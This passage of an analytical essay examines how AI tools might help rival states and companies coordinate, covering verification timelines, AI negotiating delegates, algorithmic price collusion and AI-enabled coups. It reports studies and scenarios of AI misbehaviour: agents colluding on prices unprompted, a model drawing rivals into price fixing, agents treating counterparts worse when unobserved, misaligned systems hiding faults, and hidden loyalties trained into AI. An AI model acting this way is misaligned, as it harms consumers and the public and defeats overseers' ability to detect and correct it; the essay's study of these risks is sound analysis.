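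Even perfect security has a drawback, because the risk that rivals may steal the winning model limits the gain from racing alone. If theft became impossible, the winner could keep its lead for longer, and the payoff of 5 for racing alone in the original game might rise. A state that was behind would also lose a way to catch up, so it might fear a permanent disadvantage more. Weight security helps a leader that wants to pause, but it could make a leader that wants to dominate more dangerous. A leader could ease its rivals' fear by letting inspectors confirm that it has paused or by sharing some of the model's benefits.

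Security also can't stop rivals from catching up through their own work. If other developers can match a model in about half a year, a leader that pauses for longer than that loses its advantage even if nobody steals anything.

### Screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks

Some defences protect people from dangers that a race might spread, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A specialist reviews any suspicious order before the company fills it. AI can help by estimating what an unfamiliar sequence would do. A team led by Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that updated screening software detected many more AI-designed variants of harmful proteins, though not all.

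Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it. A company that screens has to pay reviewers and delay some honest customers, while a competitor that doesn't screen is cheaper and faster. Suppliers therefore face a smaller version of the original race, and they need a law or an agreement to get out of it.

If a dangerous virus spreads anyway, early detection can limit the harm. Laboratories can sequence genetic material from sewage or travellers' samples, and AI can search the sequences for viruses that are unfamiliar or quickly becoming more common. If infections double every four days, a system that detects the virus 12 days sooner will catch it when one-eighth as many people have been infected, for example 1,000 instead of 8,000.

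Governments also need a reason to report what they detect. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expects travel restrictions may delay its report, even if its detection system is good. Other countries could promise compensation in advance, but they would then have another agreement to negotiate and keep.

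Biological defences would probably do little to stop a race between states. They mostly reduce the damage from disasters that either side's AI might help a third party cause, so they raise the payoff of a mutual race as well as the payoffs of the other outcomes. They are valuable mainly because they protect people whether or not the states agree.

### When a shield looks like a weapon

A defence can alarm a rival if it also makes attack safer for its owner. Missile defence is the best-known case. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate, so a state that could shoot down the other's missiles would have less to fear from striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that strictly limited such defences, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

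A half-built shield can also provoke an early attack, as any rapid shift in power can. Suppose the first side in the dispute over the prize has a 60% chance of winning now and is building a shield that will raise this to 85% next year. The second side expects 30 from fighting now but could get at most 25 once the shield is ready. It does better by attacking before then, even if the first side never intended to use the shield for an attack.

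Cyber defence can raise the same suspicion. A model that finds flaws in a state's own software can also find them in a rival's, and the two states may use the same programs. A government that learned of a flaw could patch its own computers and keep the discovery secret. Its rival would see only that the government had a powerful model and was becoming harder to attack.

The usual reply is that states should share their defences or make them public. If both sides got the same shield at the same time, the odds could stay at 60–40 and neither would need to attack early. But a rival has no more reason to trust a promise to share than any other promise. When President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev replied at the 1986 Reykjavik summit that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. The summit ended without a deal, largely because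 of the dispute over missile defence.

Software repairs are easier to share convincingly. Once a maintainer publishes a patch for open-source software, anyone can examine and install it, and nobody can take it back. A company can also share what its model finds without sharing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported in August that customers could have a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, scan their code but would receive only the results. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. The scanning service is less reassuring to a rival state than a public patch, because the state would have to send its code to an American company and trust that company to report everything it found.

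Sharing can also upset the balance of power. Suppose the second side's 40% chance of winning depends heavily on its ability to disrupt the first side's computers. If public patches cut that chance to 15% within a year, the second side has the same reason to attack early as if the first side had built a private shield. Gradual repairs would give the two sides time to adjust their terms. A sudden, very successful clean-up of the world's software could be more dangerous between great powers, even though it would make almost everyone else safer.

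A shared shield may also make war less damaging, which would make a deal harder to reach. If each side's loss from a fight falls from 10 to 4, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 50–70 to 56–64. Agreement would then become impossible if the rivals' forecasts differed by more than 8 percentage points, rather than 20.

What a defence protects therefore matters, as well as who has it. During the Cold War, many strategists thought it safer to protect missile silos than cities, because a state whose missiles could survive an attack had no need to fire first, while a state with protected cities might risk starting a war. By the same reasoning, rivals could begin by securing the systems that control nuclear weapons and warn of an attack. A state that does this discourages surprise attacks on itself without weakening its rival's ability to retaliate.

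## Whether the tools would arrive in time

An AI system that could mediate between great powers might also be able to design its own successor or upset the balance of power. If both abilities arrive together, the danger begins at once, while people still have to build the tool, install it, test it and persuade governments to use it. Let *C* be the date when AI becomes good enough for a tool, *L* the time from then until rivals rely on it, and *D* the date when AI becomes dangerous. The tool is in time only if

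*C* + *L* < *D*

If *C* and *D* are the same date, the tool arrives *L* too late. To arrive in time, it must either work with AI much weaker than the AI that creates the danger or need little further work once the AI it uses is ready.

Some tools meet the first condition. Counting chips requires no AI, and today's models can already forecast and audit. For these tools, *C* has passed and only *L* matters. The objection is much stronger against an AI enforcer with power over states.

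### Research, installation, a track record and adoption

In the scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China slow AI down under a monitored agreement. The AI Futures Project's announcement calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, and could then fit it to existing chips.

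These estimates may be optimistic. Research on verifying AI development began in 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3, and was still at the pilot stage in mid-2026, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo was building its own pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. But few people have worked on the problem. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side, by some optimistic measures. More people and money could speed up the research considerably.

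Installing the devices should be affordable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, puts the cost at a few billion dollars at first and perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. The time needed is harder to estimate, because factories must make the devices and both sides must inspect them. Features built into the chips themselves won't be available until there is a new generation of chips.

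Building a track record also takes time. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of monitoring, the parties need 300 cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that an AI auditor gets fewer than 1% wrong. They could stage 300 test cases in a day, but if an agreement produced ten real cases a month, the same record would take two and a half years. Staged cases are better evidence if someone tries hard to cheat in them. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing already runs such trials, in which a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the failures.

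Adoption by governments can take the longest. Scientists began preparing the monitoring for a complete nuclear test ban in 1976, and states adopted the treaty in 1996. The monitoring network can detect even very small seismic events, but almost thirty years later the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force (European Leadership Network, 2025).

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban within ten months of the crisis, but the treaty left out underground tests after a dispute over inspections. A scare may therefore produce a quick agreement, but only on things governments can already verify.

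The table adds up the delays in months.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 | 24 |
| Installation | 6 | 18 |
| Track record | 6 | 30 |
| Adoption by governments | 10 | about 360 |
| Total, one step after another | 34 | about 432, or 36 years |

The research figures are the one to two years that Alexander reports, and the adoption figures come from the two test bans. The installation figures and the six-month track record are illustrative guesses.

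### How much time is left

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Institute for Progress cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predicting full automation of AI research by 2028. Some other forecasts are later.

| Event | Date | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 15 |
| Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | 24 |
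| Superintelligence in *AI 2040* if governments don't act | 2030 | 37–48 |
| Over 99% of AI research tasks automated, in a simple forecast by the research organisation METR | By 2032 | about 60 |

In the quick case, the tools arrive in October 2029, too late for the first two dates but in time for the others. If governments negotiated while engineers were still working, the quick case would take 24 months instead of 34, and the tools would arrive right at Kokotajlo's median forecast date.

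The assumption about adoption time matters most. The research estimates differ by a year and the dates in the second table by less than four years, but the adoption estimates range from ten months to three decades. The tools could well arrive in time if governments act as quickly as they did after the Cuban missile crisis, but at the pace of the complete test ban they would be too late even if the research took no time.

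The deadline for these tools may come after research is automated, since automated research is not itself a catastrophe. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026, and that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. But an agreement to limit automated research would need its monitors in place before the research accelerated.

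Recent measurements show fast progress in software engineering, one of the two main abilities that automated research needs. According to the Institute for Progress, the length of engineering tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles roughly every seven months. At that pace, AI would handle tasks more than four times as long by March 2028. In a long-running Anthropic experiment on speeding up the training of an AI model, the company's models now clearly outperform people given a fixed amount of time.

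The other ability is "research taste", or deciding which experiments are worth trying, and the evidence for it is less clear. Anthropic's findings over eight months suggest that its models quickly became good at open-ended tasks from its technical staff, where the model has to choose among several approaches. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming close to automation, but the trends are strong enough that it would be unwise to count on having until 2032.

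### Cheap AI labour speeds up only part of the work

The same AI labour could help build the tools. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in one project on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Researchers who verify agreements or test mediators could get similar help.

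But AI labour does much less to shorten the other steps. Suppose AI makes all research ten times faster. The quick case falls from 34 months to about 23, because only the 12 months of research shrink. A dangerous capability that was 24 months of research away would arrive in 2.4 months. The tools would then arrive almost 21 months after the capability, instead of 10.

The real difference would probably be smaller, since AI researchers must still wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. AI could also help officials read evidence and compare proposals. Kokotajlo expects society to change at a speed somewhere between that of people and that of their AI assistants, which he imagines thinking a hundred times faster. But a government that uses an AI assistant to assess the evidence for an AI auditor must first trust the assistant.

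General progress in AI therefore may not solve the timing problem. It would make the tools arrive sooner but could bring the danger forward by even more. Tool builders need to speed up their own work relative to the rest of AI development.

### Changing the order in which capabilities arrive

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that the tools could arrive in time, and that speeding up their development slightly could be enough. When AI is improving quickly, its capabilities can change greatly in a few months. If builders saved six months, a tool that would have come three months after the danger could come three months before it.

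Finishing a tool sooner gets it ready before the danger only if it would otherwise have been slightly late. If a tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the danger to 24 months after it, the chance that it would be less than six months late, and so that saving six months would change the order, is one in eight. That is a modest chance for any single project, but it could matter a lot if the danger is a war or a permanent loss of control. A late tool may still help somewhat, for instance if the danger grows over several years.

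Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways to save time:

- **Data.** Developers could collect examples of the work they want AI to do. To build an adviser that prevents serious mistakes, they might gather a dataset of past decisions and the errors in them. Researchers could also save working notes and conversations, which usually disappear when a project ends.
- **Evaluation.** A good test gives developers a target and can let a system learn by repeated practice, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. For negotiation tools, someone has to decide what counts as a good deal and find a way to score it. A prize for the best test may achieve more than collecting data directly.
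- **Computing power.** As AI takes over research, progress on each tool will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. Supporters could persuade company leaders and governments to set some aside in advance.
- **Adoption and trust.** Builders can make a tool easier to use, establish a trusted brand and prepare important institutions to adopt it. Some users will also need better privacy protection before they share their data.

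The first two mainly shorten the time research takes. The Institute for Progress proposes something similar for verification, including shared hardware for testing and prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. The hardware is an obstacle because a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, more than most small research groups can afford.

Shifting computing power could both slow dangerous AI research and speed up protective work. The Institute for Progress wants companies and governments to agree in advance on risk thresholds for automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research, stronger defences or wider use of existing AI. This would be hard for one company to do alone, because its rivals could use the time to get ahead.

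Given the earlier calculations, work on adoption looks like the most neglected of these options. Persuading two governments to begin joint trials a year early achieves more than saving two months of programming. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect most of their methods to need no general agreement, but adoption by rival states depends more on agreement because they have to accept the same tool.

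Companies will build some tools anyway, so extra work on the most profitable ones may speed them up by only weeks or a few months. 80,000 Hours warns that if the work is left to the market, the tools could arrive only after AGI. It compares the problem to mRNA vaccines. Scientists had proved the technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines that used it came only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

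### Whether this work also brings the danger closer

Work on these tools could attract money and talent to AI in general, or improve dangerous abilities such as planning. 80,000 Hours argues that any extra excitement would be very small compared with the billions of dollars already going into AGI. It also recommends choosing safer projects, such as fact-checking rather than strategic planning or persuasion, and argues that better decisions might justify speeding up AI development somewhat.

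The reply about scale is convincing for verification, where fifty more people would double the technical field but would hardly be noticeable in the AI industry. The reply is weaker for general reasoning and planning, where an improvement made for a peace negotiator could go straight into a product that helps automate AI research. A project improves the timing only if it brings the tool forward by more than it brings the danger forward. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* names confidential AI auditing as a technology to accelerate, which seems safer than accelerating a general strategic adviser because much of the work is on secure hardware and testing.

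### If institutions set the pace

These dates could matter less if AI takes a long time to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how quickly AI affects society, even when its capabilities improve fast. They are also sceptical of a sudden leap to superintelligence.

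On this view, an army that gets a powerful model still has to buy equipment, retrain its officers and change its plans before the model shifts the balance of power. That delay could give negotiators years more than a forecast based only on capabilities would suggest. But foreign ministries and inspectorates are also slow to adopt new tools. If slow adoption delays both the danger and the tools by five years, the tools still arrive just as late relative to the danger.

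The delay helps only if it slows the danger more than it slows the tools. That may be true of a military build-up, which involves millions of people and a lot of machinery, while a monitoring agreement might need only a few thousand inspectors and engineers. It is less likely for a stolen model or an AI company that automates its own research. The company can start using a new model the day training finishes, whereas an agreement between two states needs approval from both governments.

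Progress may also be uneven. The Institute for Progress suggests that AI's gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messy, open-ended ones. In that case, tools that find software flaws or compare computing records should arrive well before tools that settle political disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritize making society more resilient, which would limit the harm if some tools came late. If institutions are as slow as they argue, work on adoption has to start early, even if superintelligence is not near.

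### When alignment itself needs a slowdown

This section has so far assumed that the tools do what their users want, but developers may not be able to make advanced AI reliable while racing. Kokotajlo thinks building an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed is probably impossible. A capable, misaligned system might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, so developers couldn't rely on fixing each failure as it appeared. He expects that they would have to stop several times to reassess their methods or restart training, which would take far more than three months in total.

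If he is right, the proposal is partly circular. Rivals would need a slowdown to get the aligned AI that is supposed to help them agree on one, so they would first have to be able to coordinate without its help.

Governments could start with tools that need little or no advanced AI. Inspectors can count chips, employees can report violations and intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres. The Institute for Progress expects those agencies to play a large part if governments want a deal before better technology is ready. It also thinks a country could enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, though this could put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

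Present-day AI could do some of the work too, if the parties confined it closely. Restricting an auditor to yes-or-no answers from inside a sealed machine limits the damage it can do, even if it isn't fully aligned. An enforcer that controls weapons or chips couldn't do its job under such confinement, and neither could an adviser meant to persuade leaders. The parties would have to wait to use these tools until developers had solved more of the alignment problem.

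An early agreement would also be cruder. Without precise monitoring, governments might have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres, and the Institute for Progress warns that "pacing" AI could then mean pausing it. Each side would give up more of AI's benefits than under a targeted agreement, so fewer governments would want to sign.

A short agreement might be enough if only the monitoring tools were missing. In the quick case, they would arrive 10 months after Kokotajlo's median date, so a one-year pause would be long enough. Even the nuclear deal with Iran, which Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten barely lasted two years, lasted longer than that. Alignment could take much longer. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade on their own, and his hope of doing so depends on large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers, which developers would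 have to create during the slowdown.

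## Who holds the tools and who is left out of the deals

A tool can be ready in time and still help only some of the people it affects. One side may negotiate with a much better AI than the other, and parties that bargain well with each other may agree on something that harms everyone else.

### When a strong delegate meets a weak one

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy. Each had $100 to spend, and AI delegates then negotiated for them for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were carried out, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. The delegates closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

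In two of three other versions of the market, Anthropic gave each employee an even chance of getting a delegate based on Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, so a weaker delegate cost its owner roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

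The employees with weaker delegates didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The sums were small and the traders were colleagues, so few had much reason to look for a bad deal. A government would study a treaty more closely, but it would also find it harder to know what a better delegate could have won.

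Telling a delegate to bargain hard had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Instructions mattered much more in the negotiation competition described earlier, where all the delegates ran on one model. Good instructions may therefore do little to make up for a weaker model.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models as delegates in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with deals between two strong delegates, buyers with a weak delegate paid a strong seller 1–2% more, and sellers with a weak delegate received 7–14% less from a strong buyer. Some weak delegates also made basic mistakes. One small model exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, and some buyers revealed a generous budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

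Protecting a weak delegate against one kind of loss may be inexpensive. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent asked for money and another held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, while which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. They then trained a small model on the behaviour of two holders that never lost, which cut its losses from 95% of the money to 1%.

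But the holder in this game has nothing to gain from the other side, so it can do well by always refusing. A treaty delegate with the same habit would turn down good agreements. Training can also make a delegate easier to exploit. When Sadab and colleagues trained another model on persuasive conversations, the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. A ministry that trained its delegate to be more persuasive could get the same result, and tests of persuasiveness wouldn't reveal the problem.

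Stronger parties don't always manage to use their advantages. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. The agents understood the information but didn't reliably get better deals with it, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. A party that learned its rival's priorities by spying might therefore gain little from sharing them with such an agent, though better models may learn to use them.

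People's time is another unequal resource. Across 11,200 simulated negotiations in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), parties with a user present got payouts 13.7% higher on average, and their agents misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often. A large foreign ministry could assign staff to every negotiation, while a small one might have to leave most of its agents unattended. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that the number of agents matters as well as their quality. A rich state could have a thousand agents search a draft treaty for loopholes at once.

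### Who can use what in late 2026

The best models are available only inside the companies that make them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt that these models can be released safely, and some people in the field want to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic had disclosed in August that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026). The company called it one of many experimental versions that it never meant to release.

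Selected partners are next to get access. When OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release its Astra model, it planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

The US government also affects who gets access. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. The government approved a broad launch in July.

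The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. It gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. The Center, a liberal advocacy group, offers no evidence that this has happened, but the rules are secret, so outsiders would have trouble finding out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), by the same writer, notes that in October outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. An ally that negotiated through an American model would have to plan for losing access to it partway through the talks.

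Anyone with enough chips and engineers can run an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap in September at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. By that measure, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight ones could.

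A state without AI companies can therefore have a delegate only a few months behind the best public ones, though further behind the models that companies keep to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing anything as good, a 93-day gap grows to about nine months. A small state bargaining with China or the United States would also have to decide whether to trust a delegate that a company in one of those countries had trained.

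### When inequality changes the split and when it prevents a deal

In the dispute over a prize worth 100, both sides would rather settle than fight if the first side gets between 50 and 70. Two equally good delegates might settle on 60. If the first side has a much better delegate, it might get 69 and leave the other with 31. The second side then gets 9 less than it would have with an equally good delegate, but still slightly more than the 30 it expects from fighting. Within the bargaining range, inequality usually reduces the weaker party's gain without leaving it worse off than having no agreement, because it can refuse any deal that would.

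That protection depends on the weaker party understanding the offer. Suppose the weaker party would get 30 without a deal and receives a proposal that looks worth 35, but fears that a stronger AI has hidden clauses in it that would lower its value by 20. If it thinks the chance of this is more than 25%, it should refuse, even if the offer is honest. If the offer looked worth 40, it could accept up to a 50% chance. The stronger side must therefore offer better terms to make up for the other's distrust, or help it get an adviser it trusts.

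Unequal monitoring can also prevent a deal. In the monthly race described in the opening section, a side gained by cheating if its rival took two months to notice, but not if the rival took one. If one side's inspectors need one month to detect cheating and the other's need two, the better-equipped side would gain by cheating. Its rival knows this and won't agree to hold back. The better-equipped side then loses a good agreement because its rival's tools are too weak, so it has a selfish reason to share better ones.

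A secret model can have the same effect. Suppose an unreleased model raises the first side's chance of winning a fight from 60% to 85%. The first side will insist on at least 75, while the second side, which doesn't know about the model, will concede at most 70. Like Japan in 1904, the first side can't easily prove its strength without revealing its secret.

People also reject offers they find insulting. In laboratory experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people often refuse offers of less than a fifth of the money. The 69–31 settlement gives the second side 1 of the 20 points the two sides save by not fighting. A parliament might well vote it down if the split were uneven only because of a delegate's skill.

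### How good coordination can harm outsiders

Two shops that sell the same goods are in the same position as the two racing developers. Both do better if both keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Fast detection of cheating would help both pairs escape this dilemma. The two cases differ in their effects on outsiders, whose payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Each company gets | Outsiders get | Total |
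|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops compete on price | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Two shops keep prices high | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Two developers race | 1 | −10 | −8 |
| Two developers hold back | 3 | −2 | 4 |

The shops gain 4 in total from their agreement, and their customers lose 7. The developers' agreement also has a downside for outsiders, who must wait for better models, but it spares them a much larger risk. A mediator that works only for the companies would recommend both agreements.

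AI can produce something like the shops' agreement even when nobody asks for it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't message each other and weren't told to collude, but they quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected prices. The agents' written plans suggested that they were avoiding price wars. Companies with no intention of colluding could therefore end up in what amounts to a cartel, even if their pricing agents follow instructions.

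Other simulations have produced more elaborate arrangements. In one by Lin and colleagues, AI agents that sold several products divided the market, with each coming to dominate some of the products. Early in 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had drawn its competitors into fixing prices in a simulated vending business. The agents could exchange messages and were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their money. These markets are much simpler than real ones, with few sellers and no regulators, so the results show what agents may try but are weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

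A confidential mediator could make deliberate collusion easier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. It alleged that competing landlords gave the company private data and that its recommendations helped them keep rents up. A sealed machine that received every landlord's limits and revealed only a proposed rent would help landlords do this while leaving less evidence for prosecutors to find.

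### Safety cooperation or a cartel

AI companies now face a similar accusation over safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

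A joint delay leaves customers with a weaker product for longer, as an agreement to restrict supply would, but it also gives developers time to find dangerous faults, so subscribers and companies can describe it very differently. Public support for a policy doesn't prove that companies have agreed to follow it, and American courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour by competitors.

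An actual agreement would be riskier, because good intentions are a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Developers who agreed to delay their models because competition was making AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

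In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make an agreement on testing legally safer for the companies without letting them discuss prices or divide up customers. An AI auditor could help by confirming that each company had run its tests and logging everything the companies exchanged. Regulators could read the log, but they couldn't determine from it whether a three-month delay was longer than safety required. If a law set the testing period, the companies would need no agreement of their own.

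### Replacing people who might refuse

The most extreme danger is that a small group could use the tools to seize a country. Plotters usually need many helpers, any of whom may refuse or inform on them. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet Union tried to take power, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. If each person in a plot has a 95% chance of staying loyal, independently of the others, a plot that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of keeping them all. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%.

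*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could also train hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, or gain exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning and hacking. An AI that reliably does what its users want makes the first danger worse unless its developers have also trained it to refuse illegal orders. Even then, whoever controls the training could remove the refusals.

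Keeping the strongest models inside companies would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would also give a few executives or officials AI that nobody else could match. As Anthropic told Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to assist with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to powerful systems. Those bodies could include courts and legislatures, which would otherwise have to judge the actions of a government that had much better AI advice than they did.

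80,000 Hours guesses that malice causes few harmful decisions, which is somewhat reassuring about everyday uses of the tools but much less so about coups. If a thousand people had enough access to attempt a coup and only one in five hundred was willing, two potential plotters would remain, and one success might be impossible to reverse. 80,000 Hours recognises this danger and recommends getting the tools to enough people and key institutions that no group gains a dangerous advantage.

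### Wide access and tools for large groups

Wide access would reduce many of the losses that the bargaining experiments revealed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses having governments fund a basic delegate for everyone, and certifying agents so that people can deal only with agents of similar ability. Certification could work in a market with many sellers, but it wouldn't help a small state that has to negotiate with a particular great power. The paper also makes the more hopeful point that personal agents could weaken online platforms' hold over their users.

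Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make them equal. Sharp and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model still need computing power and engineers, and that people with few alternatives may depend most on a service that fails them. Wide access also spreads dangerous abilities. A delegate that can find loopholes in a contract can also find them in a constitution. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

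Easier coordination may help large groups more than small ones, because large groups find it harder to organise now. Suppose five companies gain $20 million each from a price agreement that takes $15 from each of ten million customers. The customers lose $150 million in total, more than the $100 million the companies gain, but none of them will spend $30 worth of time on a complaint to recover $15. If AI delegates reduced that to $1 worth of time, joining a complaint would be worthwhile for any customer who thought it would raise their chance of getting the money back by more than one in fifteen. Some customers would still leave the work to others. Their delegates could reduce this problem by promising to join only if enough other customers joined too.

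Forethought sketches a system that interviews up to 300 people separately, maps their disagreements and keeps revising a proposal until it has broad support. But running AI for so many people costs money, and Forethought expects wealthy groups to get such tools first unless someone makes a special effort for the rest of society.

Forethought also proposes tools for public oversight. An agency would regularly copy its internal records into a secure store run by or for an oversight body. AI would compare the records with the agency's public statements and flag contradictions for human investigators, who would not need to read everything else. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A system that compared the Post Office's public assurances with its internal fault reports might have exposed the problem years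 earlier.

Builders could start with public documents, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and check whether the AI finds the known deceptions. An American inspector general, who already has legal access to an agency's files, could then use a similar tool to test whether the agency had good reasons for withholding documents. Continuous access would probably need new laws. False accusations would be a danger here too, so Forethought suggests letting the accused institution reply with further evidence.

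An institution that expects the audit may falsify its records, perhaps with AI's help. Detecting this is much harder than finding contradictions in records that nobody has falsified, so the tool is likely to work better against carelessness and ordinary cover-ups than against plotters who have planned for it. Plotters would still have to keep false records consistent for months, which takes work and leaves more to discover.

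### Choosing designs that favour defence

Because of these dangers, Forethought hopes builders will choose "defense-favoured" designs, which help people protect themselves more than they help anyone exploit others. It thinks transparent group discussions are fairly safe, and so are widely shared tools for finding weaknesses in an organisation's rules. If only one faction had these tools, it could use the weaknesses to take control, but if everyone had them, members could fix the rules first, provided the people in charge were willing to change them.

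The main argument for starting to build these tools now is that somebody will build them anyway. Careful builders could influence which versions appear and how widely they spread, and good coordination could help society resist cartels and plotters. Forethought expects the benefits to outweigh the harms for some versions, but it isn't confident which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

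The argument also depends on careful builders keeping their influence. If companies pay more for private price coordination than citizens can pay for oversight, commercial versions may spread faster, however the first tools were designed. Nobody has yet tested whether tools for large groups and oversight bodies can keep up with small groups using the same technology in secret.

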